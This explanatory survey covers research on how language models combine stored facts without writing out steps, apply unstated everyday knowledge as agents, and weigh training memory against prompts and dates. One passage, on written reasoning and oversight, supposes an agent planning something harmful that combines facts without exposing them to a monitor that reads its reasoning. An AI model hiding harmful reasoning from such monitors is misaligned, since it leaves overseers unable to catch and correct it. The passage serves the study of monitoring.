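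In a variant of the test, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 about 86% when they had to add two stored numbers, such as the atomic number of one element and the age at which someone died. When they had to name the element whose atomic number is the sum of two such numbers, their accuracy fell to 36% and 7%. These models therefore find it fairly easy to recall two facts side by side, but much harder to use the result of one recall to start another.

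*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models combine facts in the weights and facts in the prompt. The researchers built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with thinking off. They kept only chains in which the model knew each fact. When the facts were in the prompt, they used invented names so that memory couldn't help, and mixed in 16 similar chains as distractions.

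| Where the facts were | Two steps (%) | Six steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the weights | 37–64 | 2–6 |
| Only in the prompt, under invented names | 100 | 4–29 |
| In both, under real names | not given | 36–71 |

Accuracy from memory alone fell to 12% or less by four steps. Detkov and colleagues removed chains whose distant members had a direct link in Wikidata, but the distant members of the remaining chains could still have appeared together in the training text. Even the 37% to 64% figures may therefore overstate how well the models combine stored facts.

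The newest models go further. In an informal test described in a blog post, Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 self-written prompts, with at least 20 tries each. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens on any try. Four of the questions ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one for whom a certain city's airport is named, and each version identifies that city less directly than the one before:

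| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By name: Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, but the Danube is "the longest river" through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but Ulm is Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

The answer is the same in every row, so a habit of guessing it would help equally with all four. The steady fall suggests that Astra works through the chain but can complete only a limited number of steps. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rary, and Sol's at two or three. These estimates are rough because there were few questions, all written by one person, but the difference between the models is too large to be due to sampling chance.

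### Do the layers take the steps in order?

To name radon in a single pass through its layers, a transformer has to find the number 86 in one layer and look up element 86 in a later one. If the weights that link 86 to radon come before the layer where 86 emerges, the computation has already passed them. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, supported this account by copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which let models answer some two-step questions they had previously gotten wrong.

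Storing facts in the wrong order across the layers can't be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck, and Balesni and colleagues point out that accuracy should then be around 50%, not at chance. They also forced the right order by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on who is married to whom and only the middle layers on who was born where. The model still couldn't combine the facts.

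*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why models can know two facts but fail to combine them. Small transformers trained from scratch on invented subject-relation-object facts and some two-step questions learned to answer a new two-step question only if its second fact had already been the second step of another two-step question in training. They always failed if that fact had appeared only by itself. When a model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into a word, so the upper layers don't learn to look up a fact about the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first step.

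This would mean that a model has to store a fact in the lower layers for direct questions and again in the upper layers for use as a later step. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measures how many two-step questions transformers of different sizes can learn. Its results also fit the hypothesis that a model must learn each fact twice to combine facts without writing out the steps, but only once if it writes them out. This is another reason to think the estimate of how many facts fit in a model is too high.

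Zhang and colleagues removed the problem in their small model by making the upper layers share the weights of the lower ones. The model then uses the same weights twice, so the second pass can start from the bridge and use the same stored facts as the first. With this looped design, the model generalised to every kind of two-step question in their test. According to press reports, GPT-6 Astra uses such a design, and Subramani suspects that it explains the model's long chains. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, cautions that the reports may have misunderstood the technique and that a larger model without loops could show the same effect.

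Other evidence goes against the idea that models take the steps in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions of up to four steps that the models had answered correctly. The researchers copied activations into a different prompt and had the model describe them, to find the layer where each item in the chain first became readable. On two-step questions, the bridge became readable before the answer, as expected. In Llama, the bridge was readable at the end of the subject's name from about layer 5 on average, and the answer at the end of the question from about layer 10. On four-step questions, the final answer became readable at about layer 4, before even the first bridge, which became readable at about layer 6.

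Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers retrieve many items related to the question, including the answer, and that later attention layers select one. This extends the account of single-fact recall in which a model retrieves many facts about a subject before selecting the right one. However, an answer that is readable before the steps leading to it could also come from a shortcut, in which words in the question suggest the answer directly. This is most likely for the longest questions, which models seldom answer by working through every step. GPT-J answered only 42 of 680 four-step questions correctly, and the analysis of four-step questions uses those 42. The two accounts may therefore describe different routes to an answer, with models following the steps in order when they combine two facts and guessing from association when the chain is too long.

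### Storing a fact in a form the next step can use

Balesni and colleagues suspected that the bridge entity has to play two roles that training never connects. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but it needs "Hay" as an input to find Hay's birthplace. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) presents the best evidence so far for this idea and a fix based on it.

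Shi fine-tuned models on changed facts about real people and things. A fine-tuned model can state that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, but when asked who heads the state of which she is a citizen, it often names the leader of her old country or answers "Japan". Shi first located the layers that use the bridge, here the country. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, putting the model's normal activation for the right country into layers 2 to 10 largely restored the missing step, while putting it into late layers did not. The model kept using the bridge until about layer 24, but fine-tuning had not moved the activation at that layer any closer to the one for the new country. Fine-tuning had changed what the model produces near its output, while the middle layers still represented the old country.

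Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training objective that corrects those layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}=\frac{\lVert h_t(d)-e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d)$ is the activation at layer $t$ at the end of a description $d$, such as "the country of citizenship of" the woman. The target $e_t(o)$ is the original model's activation at the same layer when it processes the new country's name in "This is about Japan". Training makes the term small, so the description's activation becomes similar to that of the word "Japan". Another term keeps the activations for other people's countries from changing.

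The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 213 questions in which the changed fact was the bridge. The middle column shows how well the unchanged model combined its original facts in the same chains.

| Model | After fine-tuning | Model's own facts | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 54 | 71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30 | 51 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30 | 52 | 63 |

The results for a model with 14 billion weights fell in the same order (38, 61 and 78). On these questions, training on extra examples of two-step reasoning, as earlier methods did, worked no better than plain fine-tuning. On the test that Balesni and colleagues built from invented people and real things, the repair raised Llama's score from 17% to 49%. The highest score it could have reached, given what it knew about the real things, was 67%.

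Surprisingly, repaired facts work better than facts from pretraining. The comparison is a little unfair, because the repair trains on descriptions much like those in the questions, but the repaired models did as well on the three-quarters of questions whose description never appeared in training. Shi also applied the method to facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew. This gives the model no new information, yet accuracy rose from 75% to 89% on questions for which it knew both facts. The result suggests that some ordinary failures to combine facts have the same cause, and that pretraining too can store a fact in a form that the model can state but can't combine with another.

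The repair needs training for each fact. After it, Qwen2.5 kept only 66% of its correct answers about the same relation for other people and things, though plain fine-tuning kept even fewer (42%). All of these tests use a bridge that the model already knew from pretraining, so they don't cover the original form of the curse, in which both facts are invented.

### Two steps with the facts in view

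Some of the difficulty of combining two facts has nothing to do with memory. In Part 4.2 of the series *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu describes a test in which the prompt contains all the facts. It gives the birth years of three people and, for each of three others, only the name of someone from the first three who was born in the same year. The model has to complete a sentence giving the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%.

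The study trained 64 models of several designs from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights and at least a trillion tokens of web text each. When the prompt stated the year directly, the models were right over 99% of the time. On the two-step version, nearly all scored within five percentage points of guessing. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50%, the score a model would get by working out a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, likewise found that language models tend to guess at random when a prompt contains distracting statements.

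This seems to conflict with the perfect two-step scores that Detkov and colleagues got from facts in the prompt. Their models were finished products, many of them far larger than the 64 models, which had no post-training, so the skill may come from size, later training or both. Even the finished models did badly on another of their tests. When the prompt listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but named a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. The paper on the 64 models recommends putting simple two-step examples into pretraining early, because skills missing from a pretrained model are hard to add afterwards.

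### What written steps restore

If a model first writes "Tesla died at 86", the bridge entity is in its context. The rest of the question becomes "Which element has atomic number 86?", which the model can answer directly. The model runs all its layers again to answer it, so it no longer matters which layer holds which fact. It also reads 86 as a word, which is the form in which it learned facts about the number.

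This is why the fine-tuned models in the experiment with invented couples did well once they wrote out the steps. They had already stored the facts correctly and could follow a chain. Written steps also help with long chains, where even the best models fail without them, because each step becomes a separate question.

Even when a model writes out the steps, a wrong intermediate fact leads to a wrong answer, as it can when a model thinks about a single fact. For example, if a model is asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and it writes that he died at 87 instead of 86, it will name francium instead of radon.

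How useful written steps are for oversight depends on whether the model needs them for the task. Balesni and colleagues warn against using trivia questions to test this, because an agent planning something harmful might already have most of the relevant facts in its context, where they are easier to combine. They suggest giving agents whole tasks and checking whether a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning catches them misbehaving.

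## Agents that must apply knowledge nobody mentions

People who give agents tasks leave out what they expect anyone to know. Someone who asks for breakfast doesn't mention that the fridge has to be open before the agent can take out the milk, so the agent has to recall this from its weights without a cue. A question about Tesla's age and the chemical elements, by contrast, names the things a model has to connect.

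### What the weights add to a plan

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tested whether GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, could plan household tasks without training. They used VirtualHome, a simulated house where an agent can perform 42 kinds of action, such as "walk" and "open". The prompt contained one example task with its steps, followed by the name of a new task. Only the large models wrote plausible plans. One example of a different task can't teach a model how to make breakfast, so most of the content must have come from the weights.

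However, the simulator could run only 18% of the plans. A plan failed if it used words that the simulator didn't accept, such as "open TV" for "switch on TV", or if it skipped a necessary step, such as opening the fridge. Huang and colleagues therefore had the model propose several phrases $\hat{a}$ for each step, and replaced them with the allowed action $a$ that scored highest on

$$\max_{\hat{a}}\;\mathrm{sim}(\hat{a},a)+\beta\,P(\hat{a})$$

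$\mathrm{sim}$ measures how close the two are in meaning, according to a second language model, $P$ is the average log probability that the planner gave the phrase, and $\beta$ is the weight on $P$. They added the chosen action to the prompt before the model wrote the next step. They also replaced the fixed example with the most similar of 204 solved tasks.

These changes raised the share of executable plans to 79%, but human judges found the plans somewhat less correct. A plan is executable if the simulator can run its steps, even if the plan is just to wander around the house. One change was to add a similar solved task to the prompt, which supplied some of the knowledge, so the improved plans are weaker evidence about what the weights store than the original ones.

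Zhao and colleagues use Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, to illustrate what pretraining offers. Agents that learn by trial, error and reward often have to start from scratch in a new environment, while Voyager could make sensible decisions without training on the task. Minecraft is a favourable case because players have written about it extensively. The two kinds of agent also differ in ways other than their starting knowledge.

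Newer models supply unstated background for a much wider range of decisions. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 142 everyday choices in which an unstated condition rules out the tempting option. For example, a nearby pharmacy may be unable to fill the prescription. The models chose the workable option 84.2% of the time on average.

### Walk or drive?

Most of the errors were on questions where an object has to be present. The average on these was 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of condition. The best-known example is the car-wash question, which asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. When the question first appeared in February 2026, all four chatbots that its author tried recommended walking. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models, and only five answered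 correctly across repeated trials.

One category in Tang's BrainBench tests whether models apply knowledge that the question doesn't mention. A typical question says that a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and asks whether to walk or sail. The eight models tested averaged 40% on this category. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored 0%, so the other six averaged about 53%. The category has only five questions, so these figures are rough.

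Li and colleagues examined how a model weighs the distance against the need for the car. For seven open models, they computed the score

$$s=\ln p(\text{walk})-\ln p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means the model favours walking. Scores are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and each nat multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. A score of 2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1 for walking, and a score of −2.4 means about 11 to 1 for driving. Six of the models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8.

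They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the score for coffee, but was lower by a roughly constant amount. These invented scores show the pattern:

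| Distance | Coffee shop | Car wash (4 nats lower) | Answer for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | +8 | +4 | Walk |
| 1 km | +3 | −1 | Drive |
| 10 km | −4 | −8 | Drive |

The six models switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but its score also fell as the distance grew. It had only a weak preference for walking (0.9 for coffee 10 metres away), so a drop of 2.5 nats was enough to make it favour driving.

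The need for the car therefore seems to influence the decision but not determine it. However, the car-wash question mentions a car and the coffee question doesn't, so part of the drop could come from the association between "car" and "drive".

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model might also say "drive" because driving seems the safer answer to any question of this type. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit, which they called CORE-100. Changing a couch to a lamp, for instance, removes the problem that the object is too heavy to carry. In each pair, the more demanding option is right in one version and unnecessary in the other. People checked that each edit reversed the sensible choice. If $p_A$ is how often the model chooses the demanding option when the condition applies, and $p_R$ is how often it does so when the condition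 is gone, then

$$S=p_A-p_R$$

measures how well the model distinguishes the two cases. A model that always chooses the demanding option gets $p_A=1$ but $S=0$. The results for four of the ten models were:

| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | $S$ (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
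| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human scores are slightly inflated because the same ratings determined which pairs stayed in the test. All ten models applied an absent condition more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real condition, partly because it generally preferred the demanding option.

Questions about objects that have to be present were again the exception. Models often missed this condition, and only 47% of GPT-5.4's answers were correct. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose to drive 46% of the time.

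### Is the condition in the activations?

Li, Krishnan and Padman argued in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) that models represent the hidden condition but often fail to use it when deciding. They trained a linear classifier on activations from the end of each prompt to tell prompts in which a condition applies from rewritten prompts in which it doesn't. On scenarios left out of its training, the classifier was right for 94.5% of prompts in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. However, its output was only weakly related to the model's choice, with rank correlations of 0.13 and 0.22.

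They then interfered with the models. They ran each model on a version of the prompt that states the condition outright, and saved the activation at the last token, at the layer where the classifier did best. They put this activation into the model as it read the original prompt, much as causal tracing restores a saved activation. The table shows by how many nats the model favoured the right option over the tempting one:

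| Model | Prompt | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Condition applies | +1.40 | +7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | Condition removed | +1.66 | +0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Condition applies | +0.49 | +0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Condition removed | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

In Qwen, the change of 6.38 nats multiplied the odds of the right option by about 590, so its later layers can evidently use the condition when the activation carries it strongly enough. In GPT-OSS, replacing the activation at one layer produced a change of 0.07 nats in the wrong direction, far less than the measurement noise of about 3 nats. Its decision must therefore depend on other layers or other words.

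The activation at the last token might carry the answer ("drive") instead of the condition. Qwen's results on prompts without the condition count against this, because carrying over the answer should have pushed those decisions strongly the wrong way. Qwen already favoured the right option on average before the change, so the experiment mostly strengthened a correct preference.

The classifier results are harder to defend. The prompts came from an earlier test by much the same group, and *The Model Says Walk* reports that only 4 of 100 pairs from that test differed by a minimal edit. The two versions differed in length by about ten words on average, so a classifier could tell them apart by their wording, whether or not the model had represented the condition. The classifier was already right for 80% of Qwen's prompts at layer 3 of 40 and for 82% of GPT-OSS's at layer 2. These layers are early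 for a model to have inferred that a car wash needs a car, so wording probably explains much of the accuracy.

The paper also reports that thinking makes models apply conditions where none exist. With thinking on, accuracy on prompts without the condition fell to 22% or less, and the paper lists one accuracy below zero, which is impossible. The marking may explain these low accuracies. In *The Model Says Walk*, a marking model that had been told the condition rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to questions from which the condition had been removed. When a program read the models' choices directly, telling the models to think step by step changed $S$ by at most 0.013.

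### When someone points out the problem

A simpler way to check whether a model has the missing knowledge is to ask for it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* introduced SaliTrap, a test of 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater. Each request contains numbers that could prompt a model to calculate, but the right response is to point out the problem and refuse to plan around it. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this for 54.8% of the requests, and eight models did it for less than 30%. Models failed more often on requests that contained more numbers.

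The researchers then retested four models on some of the requests the models had failed, either asking about the relevant fact without the surrounding task or pointing out the problem. All four responded correctly in over 90% of cases. The researchers concluded that the models had the knowledge but that the task had suppressed it.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers asked again only about requests where the model had noticed the problem and complied. These made up 13% of all requests for Claude Opus 4.6, which failed to avoid the trap in about 55%. The result therefore shows that a model can notice a problem and still comply, but not that it had the knowledge in cases where it never mentioned the problem. The researchers also kept requests that had made a strong model fail, so the scores don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

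Instructions can sometimes get a model to use this knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car-wash question correctly with a bare prompt. It was right 30% of the time when the prompt added information about the user's situation, and 85% when the prompt made it state the goal of the task before answering. This suggests that writing down "get the car washed" helps the model connect the goal with the car. But *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the same instruction worked every time by itself and only 0% to 30% of the time inside a real product's long prompt. Agents usually work under similarly long prompts.

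Instructions that help on one question may also fail to teach a model when a condition applies. On the paired questions, three such instructions tested on four models produced only one reliable improvement in 12 comparisons, a gain of 0.04 in $S$ for DeepSeek R1.

### Tasks on a simulated phone

In the tests so far, models only had to choose or advise. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents that act, using 205 iPhone tasks. A language model simulated the phone by following written rules that the agent couldn't see. Each task had a simple request and several unstated requirements, such as checking that files have a backup before deleting them.

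In one task, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each wearing one of the colleague's AirPods. The agent has to connect the AirPods and turn on mono audio, because in stereo each earbud plays only one of the two channels. It also has to centre the user's balance setting, which favours the right ear. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent then has to resume it. In one attempt shown in the paper, the agent did all of this and explained that mono would let each person hear everything.

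An agent passed a task only if it met every requirement. Of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro passed the most tasks, 48.3%, although it met 72.7% of the requirements in an average task. The weakest model passed 4.9%. Thinking longer raised the scores of the best-known models by at most about 1.5 points.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter looked at 156 attempts in which an agent met only some of the requirements. Often the agent had acted without checking the calendar, the connected devices or the current settings. In other cases it turned on a feature but missed a setting that the feature depends on, or changed something without checking whether the change should be temporary. A model can know from training that earbuds play separate channels, but it has to look up a particular user's balance setting. An agent needs training memory here partly to know what to look up.

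The scores understate what agents can do on ordinary requests, because at least one leading model had to fail each task for it to be included. They also depend on the authors' view of what users expect, though two other reviewers had to agree. Agents could not ask the user questions, even though asking would be sensible in some of these tasks.

### Facts the agent was told but cannot see

An assistant may also have to connect its training memory with something the user said weeks ago. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces InMind, a test with 125 tasks of this kind. In one, the user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, and almonds are tree nuts. The assistant has to keep the allergy in an external store, while its knowledge about macarons has to come from the weights.

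Memory systems normally find stored facts by similarity. They turn the new question into a vector, fetch the records whose vectors are closest to it, and put those records in the prompt. If $q$ is the question and $M$ the store, then the answer is

$$a=\mathrm{LLM}\big(q,\ \mathrm{Retrieve}(M;q)\big)$$

Retrieval runs before the model reads anything. A note about an allergy doesn't resemble a request for a recipe, so the system doesn't retrieve it. The model has the knowledge that links the two, but it can't apply that knowledge to a note that isn't in its context.

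Each personal fact appeared partway through a long series of conversations, and 38 more followed before the test. The systems then received a direct question ("What am I allergic to?") and an indirect one, such as the request for macarons. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers.

| What the model could see | Direct question (%) | Indirect question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The fact placed beside the question | – | 84.0 |
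| A profile that is always in the prompt | 98.4 | 68.8 |
| Plain search of past conversations, best version | 97.6 | 16.0 |
| Six memory systems | 76.0–100.0 | 3.2–14.4 |

Most systems answered the direct questions well, so their stores contained the facts. But for indirect questions, none of the six systems retrieved the fact into its prompt more than 12.0% of the time. MemoryOS, the best of the six, retrieved the fact for 7.2% of the tasks and gave a suitable answer for 14.4%, so about half of its successes came without the fact. A general warning about allergies might be enough to pass.

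Searching repeatedly didn't help either. One system that could search up to fifteen times answered at most 7.2% of the indirect questions correctly. Suppose a cat owner asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. To find the note about the cat, the system has to recall that lilies poison cats and then search for a cat, although nothing yet suggests that the user has one rather than a bird or a toddler.

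The profile was a text file of at most 200 lines that GPT-5-mini rewrote after each conversation and that was included in every prompt. It worked much better because the model saw the fact and the question together. The direct questions show that the file almost always contained the fact, so most of the drop from 84.0% to 68.8% probably comes from the model failing to connect the fact with the question when the file also contains many other facts. A profile also has limited room, so someone has to choose what goes into it. MemoryOS already keeps a profile, but it seldom included the important fact.

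The gap between 84.0% and 14.4% results partly from how the test was designed. Li, Du and colleagues discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact resembled the question, leaving tasks on which similarity search should fail. The test therefore shows that such failures exist and where they arise, but not how common they are. GPT-5-mini also graded its own answers, and the scoring did not penalise unnecessary warnings.

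### Missing, outweighed or out of view

InMind gives the clearest case of a model failing because a fact is missing from its prompt, since the same model succeeds once the fact is added. Many of the phone tasks fit this explanation too, except that the agent could have found the information by looking.

The car-wash questions need no outside information, so the failure must come from either what the weights store or how the model uses it. Recent models probably have the knowledge, since they sometimes mention the problem and then ignore it. Older models such as GPT-4o, which got all of BrainBench's questions of this type wrong, may lack it. None of these studies checked whether the model could state each condition separately and then counted only the failures on conditions it could state, as Press and colleagues did for two-step questions.

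The distance tests suggest that when models have the knowledge, the condition does push their decision the right way, but a short distance can push it harder the other way. Strengthening the condition in Qwen's activations moved its decision, which fits this explanation. GPT-OSS-20B's decision didn't move, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models often score higher, but not always. On SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 54.8% of the traps, up from 44.5% for Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. On the phone tasks, GPT-5 passed 44.9%, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%.

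DeepSeek V4 Pro's results depended heavily on the test. It distinguished the paired questions better than any other model, and about as well as people, but avoided only 14.4% of SaliTrap's traps, fewer than the older DeepSeek R1 (23.8%). Choosing the sensible one of two options seems to be easier than telling a user that a request can't work.

These studies don't cover GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, which might do better, particularly since Astra can combine more stored facts without writing them down. A right answer to the car-wash question itself would be poor evidence of improvement, because the question has been widely shared online since February 2026 and a newer model may have learned the answer in pretraining.

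## Agents whose training memory competes with what they read

Agents can fail by answering from their weights when they should have used a document, a tool or today's date. A coding agent may call a function that a library has removed since the model was trained, and a research agent may give last year's figure without looking for this year's.

### Looking things up in a familiar store

*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) studies how many pages an agent has to read to find one item in a large store. An agent searching $N$ pages without an index reads $(N+1)/2$ of them on average, while an index lets it go almost straight to the right page.

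Mainen tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini a key and asking for the value stored with it. Each page held ten items. The agent had tools for reading a page, reading the index and submitting an answer, and an attempt ended if it reached 100,000 tokens. In some versions, a main index listed sections of ten pages, and each section had its own index.

The stores held three kinds of content. One paired random numbers with random strings of letters, and another had entries like "Item 247: 247". The third paired English words such as "abattoir" with one-sentence encyclopedia facts, which the model had almost certainly met in training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

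| Items in the store | Random strings, two levels | Numbers, two levels | Encyclopedia, one level | Encyclopedia, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 200 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 27 |
| 500 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 43 |

Mainen concludes that the model recognised the encyclopedia topics and answered from its weights instead of following the lookup steps. In more than half of the attempts on the two-level, 200-item encyclopedia store, the model never read a page of data.

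The figures also fit another explanation, that the agent had trouble choosing between sections. Every failure came from running out of tokens, which happened in 22 of 30 attempts with 200 items and 17 of 30 with 500. The agent therefore seems to have kept searching without success, rather than submitting wrong answers from memory. A habit of answering from memory should also have caused errors with the one-level index, but the agent made no mistakes there up to 200 items. With the sectioned index, 100 items fill only one section, and performance collapsed once the agent had to choose between sections. Choosing a section by alphabetical order may be harder than choosing one by number. Familiar content could still be part of the cause, but separating the two explanations would take a store of invented words with invented definitions.

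Mainen reports results for a newer model, GPT-5.4, only on random strings. The model made no mistakes on them, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would fail on the encyclopedia.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

A more direct test, from Fouilhé and colleagues, puts a false capital in the prompt, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A model that answers "Warsaw" is answering from its weights. Longpre and colleagues set out a framework for such conflicts in 2021, and Yu and colleagues ran the capitals test on small models in 2023. Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that whether models follow the prompt depends strongly on whether its evidence is coherent.

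The new study covered 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights, and added five relations to the capitals. The last column is a rank correlation between a model's size and how often it followed its weights:

| Relation | Answers that followed the weights (%) | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Official language of a country | 58 | 0.43 |
| Capital of a country | 30 | 0.48 |
| Sport that an athlete plays | 22 | 0.80 |
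| Author of a book | 18 | 0.81 |
| Headquarters of a company | 7 | 0.77 |
| Founder of a company | 7 | 0.81 |

For every relation, larger models more often kept their own answers when the prompt contained a false statement, partly because they could recall more answers to begin with. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement in the prompt, so their following the prompt doesn't show that they favored it over a stored answer.

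Post-training made Qwen3 models rely on their training memory less often, by 12.7 percentage points on average, but made the instruction-following Ministral models rely on it more often, by 20.9 points.

The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital in the question-and-answer format, but it did so 95% of the time when the false statement was followed by "Of course, the capital of Poland is". "Of course" usually introduces something everyone knows, which may be why it brings out the stored fact. Stating the falsehood twice made all the Pythia models follow it in 85% to 97% of cases. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on the falsehood made all 31 models follow it more often.

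A model's tendency to trust the prompt or its weights is therefore not fixed, and a result from one wording is weak evidence about another. Fouilhé and colleagues also gave every model plain text without the usual chat format and allowed only ten tokens for the answer, so models trained to think before answering had no room to do so.

Neither the weights nor the prompt is always right. The weights are right about Poland, but a model trained before Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final has to rely on a prompt that names Spain as the champion. An agent that reads web pages encounters both cases, and the pages aren't labelled to show which one applies.

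### Facts and software that have changed

A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. The weights are out of date on anything that has changed since then. The training data also covers the last months before the cutoff thinly, because people go on writing about an event or a product for years, and much of that text had not been written yet.

Software shows this clearly because each version of a library has a release date. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for different versions of software libraries, using some functions that changed between versions and others that did not. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have a training cutoff of August 2025, and GPT-5.5 has one of December 2025, both later than every version in the test. The models still did worse on the functions that had changed, and the gap grew towards the newest releases. Scores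 on the unchanged functions stayed flat, so the newest releases were not simply harder. The study attributes the gap to how little code used the new versions when the models were trained.

*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of their calls to deprecated functions, which a library's developers have told people to stop using. The public code that models learn from will therefore contain the old call far more often than the new one. The same paper cites a study in which 37.4% of the function calls that GPT-3.5 suggested were deprecated. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

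### What year is it?

To know that a fact may be out of date, an agent needs to know today's date and roughly when its training ended. Models are often wrong about when their training ended. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff developers publish, the one the model gives when asked, and one estimated from tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, while Anthropic gives January 2025 and the latest break the tests detected was in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 gave September 2023, ten months before its estimated cutoff. Models that give too early a cutoff underestimate how much they know about recent events, which could at least make them search more.

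Developers usually put the current date in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that this corrects only part of the problem. They measured the year that a model assumes in two ways. One was to ask for it. The other was to look at verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after "In 2090 there", "will". The assumed year is the first one for which the past tense is no longer the more probable:

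$$y^{*}=\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{was, were}) < p_y(\text{is, are, will})\,\}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to these words after "In $y$ there". For 13 models without post-training, $y^{*}$ was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. A simple count of years and tenses in the training text of one family, OLMo-2, produced much the same result as the models.

They then stated a different year in the system prompt, trying 351 years in all. When asked, the models gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses moved to match it in only 1.7%. The two behaviors seem to come from different stages of training, since models pick up their tense habits in pretraining and learn to state a consistent year only in post-training. Editing the weights could change either behavior with almost no effect on the other.

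The study did not test whether the tense habit affects decisions. The habit might lead a model told that the year is 2026 to treat a 2025 election as upcoming, but it could equally be confined to sentences like those in the test.

Post-training can also cause date errors. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traces what it calls date confusion in Google's Gemini largely to the teacher model whose answers Gemini had learned to copy. Using a different teacher for a small set of prompts removed the confusion, but leaving those prompts out did not.

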